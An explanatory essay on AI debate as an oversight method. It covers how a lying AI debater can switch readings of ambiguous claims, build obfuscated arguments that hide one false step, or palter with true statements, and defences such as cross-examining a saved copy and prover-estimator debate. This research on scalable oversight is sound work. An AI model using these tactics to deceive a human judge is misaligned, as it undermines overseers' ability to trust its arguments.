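Recursion made it harder for the liar to change the subject, but it gave them more chances to change what a claim meant. Each round takes a claim out of context and restates it in very few words, which are often ambiguous.

Suppose the liar argues for a false conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two readings. X₁ is true but doesn't imply Y, while X₂ implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges X, the liar says it meant X₁. If the opponent challenges the step from X to Y, the liar says it meant X₂. The debate follows only one of these challenges, so the liar only has to defend one reading.

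One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The phrase "the iceberg's displacement" is ambiguous.

To illustrate the trick, suppose 900 grams of ice floats in a tub of water, with a 300 cubic centimetre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so, ignoring the tiny weight of the air, the iceberg takes up 900 cubic centimetres under water, of which 600 is ice and 300 is air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. The submerged ice has grown by 300 cubic centimetres, but the total volume under water is still 900, so the water level in the tub doesn't change.

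If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the liar says "the iceberg" meant only the ice. On that reading the claim is true, because the figure went from 600 to 900. If the honest debater instead denies that an increase would make the water spill over, the liar says "the iceberg" meant the whole object, including the air. If the whole object displaced more water, the level would rise. The argument fails because the whole object doesn't displace more water, but the debate is now about whether an increase would cause a spill.

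The honest debater can try to explain that the liar used the phrase differently in an earlier round. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but not reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple concept. Asking for clarification is enough when a phrase has only two readings, but when a precise definition would take more text than the judge can read, some ambiguity remains after every answer. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters have the same character limit and will also be ambiguous.

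The researchers compare this tactic to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The name comes from medieval castles with an open courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte). In an ordinary argument, a patient listener can notice the retreat, particularly if the bold claim comes back later. This is harder in a recursive debate because the judge concentrates on the final round. The liar also doesn't always retreat to the modest reading, and needs the bold one when the opponent attacks the step from X to Y.

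The puzzles could also be ambiguous, which tempted debaters to argue about what the question meant. The team therefore appointed a "question-definer", who answered questions about the wording without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

### Questioning a copy

To stop the liar from switching readings, Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate. This wouldn't work, because an opponent could always find another question to ask. Barnes said in her interview with Filan that the solution came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened since.

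In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater when the debater makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. Unlike a witness in court, who can often guess where the questions are leading, the copy doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack. This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can question the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

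In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, they attack the claim that the displacement increases. The liar can still answer at random, but the honest debater can ask about ten times and show the judge two contradictory answers.

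The copy might also refuse to choose a meaning. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, since a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to build an argument on it. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work.

An example debate about prime numbers shows the choice a liar faces. The liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by claiming that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the liar can reach a total of five only by counting 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false. Under cross-examination, the liar chooses the definition that excludes 5, so the honest debater knows to attack the claim itself.

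The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes very little of the judge's time. It also works against plain evasion, because a debater can make the opponent take a position on almost anything.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The mathematical version of debate has the same problem with ambiguity. Without cross-examination, ideal debaters can settle only the questions in PSPACE. Answering such a question may take a computer an enormous number of steps, but a description of its memory at any one moment has to be short enough for the judge to read.

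A liar might give a false result for a very long computation, and the opponent might ask for the memory's state halfway through. If the liar can write it out in full, the opponent can name the faulty half, as with the primes. But if the memory is too large to write out, the liar can only describe it loosely. The description may fit many states that follow from the start and many others that lead to the claimed result, but none that do both. This is the iceberg trick again, with "the state at halfway" as the ambiguous phrase.

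In cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the liar, saved at the start, about any bit of the memory at any step of the computation. If the copies usually give the same answer, the liar has in effect committed to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The opponent can then narrow the dispute to one incorrect step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the liar later changes one of those bits, the opponent can quote the copy's answer.

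With this addition, ideal debaters can settle every question in NEXP. These are questions where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, though the proof may be exponentially long. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits. The judge checks only the place where the debaters disagree, without reading the whole proof. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be larger.

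Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a more practical version, in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. One debater writes out all the reasoning, the other names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the first debater excludes a study as flawed, it must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "seriously flawed". The method only covers reasoning that a person could have checked by reading all of it.

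### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team needed substitutes for its experiments. In the simplest one, if a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debaters returned to that statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

The researchers also proposed debates between teams of two, with one member of each team outside the room. If a debater suspected an opponent of changing a definition when it was convenient, the opponent's partner would read the debate only up to the original statement and answer the same question. The challenger's partner would then see both answers and try to tell which opponent gave which. If the guess was correct, the challenger's team would win the debate.

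Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader of their post soon found a flaw in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge. The reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question and giving the challenger the win if the two partners' answers differed. But two honest partners could also disagree if the question were obscure enough.

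Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler arrangement, in which the teammate reads the debate up to the disputed statement and then answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a good reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

In August 2020, the team looked for outsiders to attack the protocol. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour, and Barnes considered prizes for dishonest wins if the first few testers found no holes. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could reason well but still needed help with the physics.

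By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity and structured debate as the solution to evasion. They did not report how often judges were right under the final rules, so it is unclear how close the team came to its 90% target.

### What cross-examination assumes

Cross-examination works best if the honest debater can predict what a copy of the liar will say. The researchers assumed that both debaters would be copies of one model and know everything the other knows. Human opponents lack this shared knowledge, which is partly why the human versions need so much advance communication.

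Under these rules, a liar also wants its answers to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with those of its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of players who are all copies of one another. Both members of a pair must play the same move or lose, but they can't coordinate in secret. Any rule that helps one pair coordinate is equally available to the other. They think a game like this has no stable best strategy, which could make training erratic.

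Even when cross-examination produces the right verdict, it doesn't control everything a debater conveys. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the version in which debaters report probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small errors in those reports, so a debater can shift each report slightly without losing. Over many rounds, these shifts can reveal a lot about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent deviations across rounds, which limits these shifts but gives the judge more work.

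Some newer debate protocols don't use cross-examination. *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of UK AISI's research agenda, explains that a 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate drops counterarguments to deal with obfuscated arguments. The paper lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that protection as an open problem, and describes every current debate protocol as insufficient in at least some way.

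The most demanding assumption behind the NEXP result is that the debaters have unlimited computation and can find a mistake anywhere in an argument of any size. Barnes and Christiano say that with realistic limits, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly the claims with a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify quickly with high probability. Cross-examination can make a liar commit to every detail of a long argument, but the honest debater still has to find the detail that is wrong.

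## How does a liar hide a flaw in a long argument?

Even after the OpenAI team found ways to counter evasion and ambiguity, dishonest debaters could still win by making a long argument in which nearly every step was true and nobody could find the false one. Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments at the end of 2020 and said they had no fix for them.

Here the liar doesn't know where the flaw is, unlike most liars, who know their weak point and steer away from it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, usually because they can work out the right answer another way, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. Cross-examining a copy of the liar doesn't help much, because the copy doesn't know where the mistake is either.

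### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has found. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, because it lacks a property every prime has, but this test doesn't reveal the factors.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports the result of a primality test and supports it with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable. The liar also argues in two steps, claiming that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The liar chooses X so that both claims look equally plausible.

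At least one of the liar's claims must be false, but reliably identifying a false one is at least as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the honest proof.

The liar can also cut the range into many more pieces. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the liar lists many intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has no better method than checking them all.

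Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably convince a judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding a factor. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean very little. The physics debates worried them more because the honest and dishonest arguments there were harder to tell apart.

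### How to build one

The liar starts from a false answer and looks for a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right. The sub-claim should also have about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. It must be substantial enough to support the answer, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false but plausible assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

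A liar can hide a flaw more cleanly with formal logic. "If A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose F is the false conclusion, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F"; otherwise, it is A. The liar can split both claims again using other unsettled statements, which makes four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there is still only one false claim among 1,024, so each claim on its own is 99.9% likely to be true.

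As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim. But they said they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and an outside physicist might have found them faster.

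### What the judge sees

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 500 for an even chance. Finding no error in 20 steps is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, finding no error should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 50.5%.

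A judge who checks every step of a long argument can still be unsure of the whole, because small doubts about each step accumulate. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 necessary steps, and whose possible mistakes are independent, should be only about 37% sure of the whole argument (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 90% sure of it, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of every step.

Mistakes in different steps of an argument may not be independent. If exactly one step in a 100-step argument is false and nobody knows which, each step is 99% likely to be true, but the argument is certain to fail. If all the doubt has a single source, such as whether the expert understands the subject, the argument could be 99% likely to hold. So a judge who is 99% sure of every step may still know very little about whether the whole argument holds.

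Honest arguments can look like this too. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles, and two of these arguments had grown to 20 to 30 claims or more with much of the reasoning still missing. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

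Honest arguments get this long because experts don't reason in steps that a layperson can check. A physicist may see the answer quickly by using familiar concepts and a feel for which approach will work, but in a debate they have to replace these with explicit claims. A judge therefore can't reject an argument just because the debater reached the answer in a different way.

### Alleging a flaw in a sound argument

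A liar can also attack a correct argument, because it looks like an obfuscated one. The liar says there must be a mistake somewhere in the argument's hundred steps, and admits not knowing where. Every step the judge checks turns out to be correct, but that doesn't rule out a mistake, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct too.

The honest debater's best reply is that an equally well-informed opponent should be able to point to any mistake. This works if it is true and the judge can see that it is. But the honest debater may know it only from experience. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can sense that one way of setting up a problem will be clean and another messy, but this is hard to prove to someone who has solved none.

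A simple rule about the burden of proof only changes which liars benefit. If the judge accepts any long argument in which the opponent can't locate an error, liars will write obfuscated arguments. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that the opponent calls flawed, liars will call sound arguments flawed.

### Why the New York debates went differently

Michael and colleagues had no serious trouble with obfuscated arguments, which is evidence against the idea that any skilled liar will eventually use them.

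But their task gave liars little opportunity to hide a flaw. The debaters wrote roughly 1,800 characters each in an average debate, which isn't enough for dozens of interlocking claims. The honest debater could also quote a passage from the story that contradicted the liar, and the judge could ask questions. The OpenAI debaters had no source text to quote, and their team was looking for questions on which debate might fail.

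Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge who can't follow an argument would stay close to 50%, so the debate would end in a draw rather than a confident mistake. They also suggested that, in the worst case, judges could side with a debater only when that debater has positively proved their case. Judges could then no longer infer that an unrefuted argument is reliable, and that inference is much of what makes debate useful for questions too large to check directly.

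So obfuscated arguments are probably dangerous mainly where the evidence is long reasoning and no short passage can settle the matter, as is often the case in research, engineering and forecasting.

### A trap for pretended knowledge

A liar who claims that none of a thousand intervals contains a factor has to pretend to know something about each interval. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to exploit this. The opponent secretly picks two primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of the liar about the factors of the product. Because the opponent already knows the factors, it can show that the copy is only pretending to know them.

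If the copy recognises the planted question, it can escape by admitting ignorance, so the planted question has to look exactly like the ones in the debate. That may be impossible for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where producing even one solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach and stopped requiring anyone to find the flaw in the liar's argument. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely the prover's claims are to be true. The debate runs as follows:

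1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states a probability that the answer is "yes", and the prover gets a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
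4. If these new estimates bear out what the prover said in step 2, the prover earns a reward at the estimator's expense. If they point the other way, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks the sub-claim on which the estimator seems most wrong, and this becomes the next claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the prover wins or loses points according to how far off the estimator was and in which direction.

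Suppose a lying prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can judge that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. It then gives each sub-claim a 90% probability of being true and the main claim a probability of zero.

To gain points, the prover has to pick a sub-claim and say whether the estimator's 90% probability is too low or too high. Saying "too low" earns 0.1 points if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since nine in ten sub-claims are true, the average gain is zero for either answer. A prover that knew where the flaw was could earn 0.9 points by saying "too high" for that sub-claim, but then the estimator, which has similar abilities and somewhat more computing time, should have been able to find the flaw too.

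An honest prover can make a dishonest estimator lose overall. If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 20%, it must either give some of the true sub-claims low probabilities too or contradict its own figure. In each round, the prover pursues the sub-claim with the worst estimate, until the estimator contradicts an earlier estimate or the human confirms that the current claim is true. Because the rewards grow with each round, the prover's final gain outweighs whatever the estimator won earlier by lying.

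Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to someone reviewing a large piece of code. The reviewer may not be able to find the bug, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the whole program credible, even if no single test is conclusive.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest estimator can also reject an honest prover's correct argument. If the argument has 100 necessary steps, the estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true, then reject the conclusion by claiming, like the liar above, that one unknown step is false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little by exposing the error.

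To guarantee that an honest prover wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

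Many arguments from evidence are far more stable. Suppose the conclusion is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A critic would have to discredit one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to overturn the majority. So ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study produces at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write the mathematical parts of an argument in a language that software can check, such as Lean, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. They argue that people should distrust an unstable argument anyway when every step involves fuzzy human judgement. This is a reasonable safety rule, but it also rejects correct arguments that experts would accept.

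### What the proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim, so stability matters for whether the method is useful. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable and the sub-claims are too hard for either system.

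The protection holds on average over many questions, so a liar could still succeed on some of them. The computation the estimator needs also grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a round, so the prover can only use a few at a time.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train the estimator. It shows that a good enough estimator exists by constructing one, repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth. These corrections require the answers that the debate is supposed to find, so ordinary training would have to reach a similar estimator some other way.

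The original June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### How much did it change?

After the first version came out, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title a bit misleading. The revised version has the same title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

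Someone replied to Barnes that the result should be significant news for most people who had worried about obfuscation, because liars could no longer benefit from it and the remaining difficulty was that some honest arguments would fail. Barnes answered that the failure of honest arguments had been her concern all along. Anyone can avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is to avoid being fooled without also rejecting the honest arguments that resemble them, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

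Barnes is right about those examples, because the stability condition excludes long physics arguments in which every step matters. But the protocol also gives a precise condition under which an honest prover can win even though the human checks only one final claim. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the paper leaves open.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters have a quick way to tell good steps from bad ones. Mathematicians can quickly see whether a proposed lemma in the primality proof is right, but they have no such quick test for the liar's intervals. She also wanted experiments that used well-trained judges and required very high reliability, instead of large numbers of cheap judgments that show a small improvement over a baseline. The researchers who replied agreed about the experiments, and one said the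 studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all.

### A limit, and a failed experiment

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion. It no longer estimates probabilities.

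Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when most don't. The prover must then be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive, so an opponent who picks one of these at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false sub-claim, without knowing in advance which ones are false. But if the prover says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can instead object that the argument is too delicate.

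This version protects against lies on every individual question, while prover-estimator debate does so only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if ρ is 4 at each level, only about 300 runs of the debate are needed to be 99% sure of catching a false answer.

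The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use anything about how they arrive at their answers. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suspected that a judge could trust only arguments small or robust enough for random checks to find a flaw. The proof confirms a version of this suspicion. To get past the limit, researchers would have to relax the black-box assumption or find a way to exploit the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, which is close to what Barnes hoped for.

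In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate, but the models learned almost nothing. The researchers used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, the same collection as the New York experiment, and replaced the human judge with stronger AI models. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with a larger model, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

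Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training. The models had between one and eight billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and the largest needed four days for 120 rounds of training. The provers couldn't split a question sensibly, so the theory's assumptions never held. Guan and Hou also didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the estimator resisted them. The result is a warning that the proof doesn't come with a training method, but it leaves open whether the protocol would stop a capable liar.

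### Gish gallops and document dumps

People have older ways of overwhelming an opponent with material. In a Gish gallop, a speaker makes more weak claims than anyone can answer in the time allowed. In a document dump, a party to a lawsuit hides a damaging document among masses of irrelevant ones. In both cases, the opponent could find the flaw or the document given enough time.

Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who defended the teaching of evolution, named the Gish gallop in the 1990s after the creationist Duane Gish, who used it in public debates. It works because a false claim takes seconds to make and much longer to refute. If a speaker makes 20 claims in five minutes and each takes a minute to answer, an opponent with five minutes can answer only five. The audience may count the other 15 as points for the speaker.

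An informed opponent may spot most of the flaws in a Gish gallop immediately. But the galloper offers each claim as a separate reason, so refuting five of 20 leaves 15 unanswered. In an obfuscated argument, every step is necessary, so refuting one would defeat the whole argument, but opponents can't tell which step is flawed.

The Gish gallop is much easier to counter under the OpenAI team's recursion rules, where the debate follows one disputed claim and the outcome on that claim decides the winner. Each extra weak claim gives the honest debater another claim that is easy to refute. A moderator can do something similar by making the speaker choose one claim and defend it before moving on.

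A document dump usually hides a document from only one side, since the party that buried it often knows where it is. Reading 500,000 pages at a minute per page would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A hundred people could do it in about two weeks, and search software can cut the time much further. US federal court rules also limit the tactic by requiring parties to hand over documents either as they normally keep them or sorted and labelled to match the request.

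Extra readers help because they can recognise the damaging document. They could also find the flaw in one of the obfuscated physics arguments if they had time to check every claim carefully. They would help little with the argument about RSA-2048, where checking a single large interval for factors can be infeasible for any computer.

A skilled drafter can hide something in a much shorter text. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an example from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of the New York official Robert Moses. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. Moses knew which phrases mattered, so an equally skilled opposing lawyer could have found them and shown them to the legislature.

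## How does a liar mislead with true statements and real quotations?

When a judge sees only what the two sides choose to show, a liar who controls the selection may never have to say anything false. This leaves the judge worse off than the legislators who passed Moses's bills, who could have read the full text.

A liar can mislead with a real quotation by leaving out the context that qualifies it. When the House of Commons examined the evidence for homeopathy, the British Homeopathic Association gave one paper's conclusion as "There is some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo." Immediately after that sentence, the researchers warned that this evidence was weak because the trials were poor, and that the better studies were more likely to be negative. Whether or not anyone meant to mislead, the shortened quotation makes the evidence seem much stronger than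 the researchers said it was.

A liar can also keep quiet about the evidence that decides the question. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask a direct question never found out about the fault.

A liar can also combine true claims to suggest a false conclusion. Suppose a recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and considers only one, Claire, good enough. To gain leverage in the negotiation, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewees had the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but Claire will probably conclude that the recruiter would hire someone else if she turned the job down.

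Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. A person who palters also leaves something out, but their statements can create a false belief, whereas silence works only on people who already hold one or don't ask. President Clinton paltered in a January 1998 interview when he said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". There had been one, but it had ended months earlier.

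### How well does paltering work?

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in face-to-face negotiations with 80 students. Each student played the owner of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, ran a housing firm but planned to use this land commercially. When the student asked about commercial development, the buyer admitted the plan, lied about it or gave a true but misleading answer, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

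| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price they would accept (average) | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter lowered the sellers' price by $7.2 million, about 85% as much as the outright lie did. None of the differences between the palter and the lie was statistically significant, but an experiment with 80 people could easily miss a modest difference. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth.

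The researchers then had 98 pairs of people negotiate over the same land online. They told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Among sellers whose buyer was told to palter, 83% wrongly expected housing, compared with 38% of the other sellers. The 38% is high partly because only about half of the buyers told to answer honestly did so, and a fifth paltered.

Palterers who reached a deal made 16% more profit than the other buyers. But 15% of the paltering group's negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% of the honest group's. When Rogers and colleagues included these failures, the two groups earned almost exactly the same. A dishonest debater doesn't face the same risk. The nearest equivalent to a failed negotiation is an undecided judge who stays at 50%, which is a good result for someone defending a wrong answer.

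### How deceivers and the deceived judge it

People seem to find paltering easier to live with than lying. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could admit the breakdowns, for a 30% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus. Some participants could instead lie by claiming that the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. Others could palter by saying that it drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5°F (about −21°C), for a 60% chance.

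Participants were less likely to lie than to palter (mislead with true statements), even though lying paid more. Of those who had the option to lie, 55% lied, while 71% of those who had the option to palter did so. Participants rated the palter 4.1 and the lie 2.1 on a seven-point scale of ethics.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 57% for keeping quiet to mislead and only 21% for telling outright lies. About a third considered their own palters honest, while 5% considered their lies honest.

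These survey figures need some caution. Harvard later found that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers. She has denied this. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The experiments therefore probably don't depend on data she collected.

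Palterers focus on whether each statement was true, but the people they mislead focus on what they came to believe and judge the palterer more harshly. Rogers and colleagues showed 258 people the same misleading reply about a used car, casting some as the seller and some as the buyer. The sellers rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while the buyers rated the seller at 2.5. The gap was wider in the online land negotiations, where buyers who had been told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, but sellers rated those buyers at 2.8 after learning about the commercial plans.

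People judge their own paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question. In a final experiment with 255 people, participants who had paltered about an engine rated themselves lower if the buyer had asked about it (2.7) than if the buyer had only voiced a suspicion (3.4).

An AI debater trained to win may have no such scruples, but it could still learn to palter, because an opponent can't refute a true statement. If the opponent exposes the palter, the judge may well react strongly against it. The New York judges turned against debaters caught in a lie, and participants in these experiments rated an exposed palter nearly as badly as a lie. But the experimenters had told the participants that the other side had misled them. In a debate, the honest debater has to convince the judge of this while the liar insists that every word was true.

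### Restoring the context

Quoting out of context is also called "contextomy". The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word to describe how the Nazi editor Julius Streicher cut up passages from the Talmud so that they seemed to recommend greed and murder. In research published in 2005, Matthew McGlone reported that the false impression can linger even after people see the original quotation in context, so an opponent who supplies the missing words may undo only part of the damage.

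Even so, showing the judge what is missing probably helps. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared bare warning labels on misleading posts with notes that explained the problem. The explanations raised people's ratings of how misleading the posts were by a further 5.5 percentage points and made no significant difference to ratings of accurate posts. An honest debater should therefore quote the missing passage and not just complain that something is out of context, although the gain in this experiment was small.

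US federal courts try to restore missing context quickly. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require it to introduce any other part, or a separate statement such as an earlier letter in the same exchange, that in fairness should be considered at the same time. The other side can do this before presenting its own case. The committee that drafted the rule was concerned that correcting a misleading excerpt later in the trial might not be adequate, which fits McGlone's finding.

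A dispute between historians shows the kind of excerpt the rule is meant for. Lerone Bennett Jr. cited a letter in which Abraham Lincoln said he had not openly opposed the anti-immigrant Know-Nothing Party because its members were "mostly my old political and personal friends". In the rest of the letter, Lincoln described his break with these friends and said he expected to have to oppose them openly. If a lawyer read Bennett's excerpt to a jury, the opposing lawyer could ask for the rest immediately.

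Until December 2023, Rule 106 covered only written and recorded statements, and some courts refused to admit the missing part if it was hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. An amendment removed both restrictions. But the rule still works only if an opponent knows what is missing and asks for it, and it doesn't cover a decisive document that neither side has mentioned.

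### The film producer's Swiss bank account

The law is more lenient toward a witness who gives a true but misleading answer. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified in his company's bankruptcy proceedings. A lawyer asked if he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months.

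Both answers were true. But Bronston had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, which he no longer had by the time of the hearing. His second answer suggested that only the company had ever had a Swiss account, and a jury convicted him of perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, ruling that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the witness intends it to mislead.

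The Court expected the lawyer to notice that he had asked about Bronston but received an answer about the company, and to follow up. One more question would have exposed the evasion. The justices also didn't want juries to convict a witness by guessing why he had given an unresponsive answer.

An answer that understates a number may not count as literally true. The trial judge had told the jury that a man who entered a store 50 times in a day might commit perjury if he was asked how many times he had entered and said five. The Supreme Court doubted that such an answer was even technically true.

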